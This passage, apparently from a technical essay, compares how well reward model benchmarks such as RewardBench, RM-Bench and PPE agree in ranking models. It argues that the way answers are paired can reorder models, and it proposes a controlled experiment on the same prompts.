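| PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.93 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

The agreement with RewardBench holds up well. Agreement with RM-Bench is weaker, and with so few models it could be anywhere from modest to very strong. There may be no relationship with human preference, because most of the remaining 0.46 correlation depends on the weakest of the 14 models. Without that model, the correlation is 0.14.

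Some drop in correlation is expected, because noise has more effect when models are closer in ability. The 14 models span 22.8 points on RewardBench 2 but only 5.3 on RM-Bench and 4.0 on PPE's human votes. Still, someone choosing between decent reward models is choosing within that narrow range, so the lower correlations are the relevant ones.

A model's rank can depend heavily on the benchmark. One model, trained for one epoch on the Skywork mix alone, ranks fifth of the 14 on RewardBench, with 87.1%, but thirteenth on RM-Bench, with 66.1%. This fits its training data, which includes off-topic pairs like those in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, but training on that data evidently doesn't make a model ignore style.

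The intervals also treat the models as independent, which they aren't, because all 14 are 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.1 family that Malik and colleagues trained on one or both of two data collections. Models from different developers differ in more ways. Across the 21 models that Wang and colleagues compare in *Diffusion Reward Models*, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench is only 0.35, or 0.16 without the one Skywork V2 model.

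Among eight older open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, RewardBench scores correlate at 0.84 with RewardBench 2 scores but at 0.07 with RM-Bench scores. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is plausible because RewardBench and RewardBench 2 both include off-topic answers and refusals, while RM-Bench deliberately sets style against correctness.

The Skywork developers reach a similar conclusion from 31 open reward models. As scores on RewardBench rise from about 80% to above 90%, scores on the newer benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. They also find that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data, so a crowded leaderboard can contain few distinct models.

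Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N sampling results across 113 reward models, which is the most important figure for practical use.

The correlations suggest that a benchmark's design matters a good deal for ranking decent reward models but little for spotting bad ones. It matters most when the models come from different developers, as they usually do when someone is choosing one.

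### The same prompts under several designs

In all these comparisons, a disagreement between two benchmarks could come from the prompts, the generators, the labels or the way the answers are paired. Separating these causes would require building several kinds of item from the same prompts and running the same reward models on each kind.

RM-Bench comes closest to a controlled test, because its Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons rearrange the same six answers to each prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for nine older reward models. Their scores span less than 9 points on Normal (71.4 to 80.0%), where the paired answers match in style, and more than 20 points on both Easy and Hard, where the styles differ. Pairing answers of different styles therefore separates the models much more, but models that score higher on Easy tend to score lower on Hard. The correlation is −0.41, which could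 be chance with only nine models.

LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranks first of the nine on Easy (92.4%) but eighth on Hard (45.5%), while InternLM2-20B-Reward ranks first on Hard (62.8%) and eighth on Easy (79.4%). Their Normal scores are within a point of each other, and their overall scores within about a point. The prompts, answers and labels are the same at each difficulty level, so which model scores much higher depends only on how the answers are paired.

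*Patterning in Practice* produced the same effect in a single model. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the model's training data, its accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The overall RM-Bench score fell by only 0.4 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4, so the two averages alone would have shown almost no change.

Other experiments vary a different part of the design but report fewer results. Malik and colleagues compare natural and planted factual errors but don't give scores for individual reward models, so we can't tell whether the ranking changed. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues vary the number of answers. When items have three answers instead of two, their reward model's score falls from 74.5% to 62.5% on RMB's harmlessness items and from 80.0% to 68.2% on its helpfulness items. They report this only for their own model, so the results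 show how much harder the three-answer items are for that model but not whether they separate models better.

No study has yet directly compared off-topic answers, planted errors and natural errors on the same prompts. RewardBench 2's Focus set would be a reasonable place to start, since each of its prompts already has one good answer and three off-topic ones. Someone could plant an error in the good answer, collect a natural failure for the same prompt from the same generator, and run a few dozen reward models from different developers on all three kinds of pair. Checking the natural failures would take the most work, because most of these prompts have no answer key.
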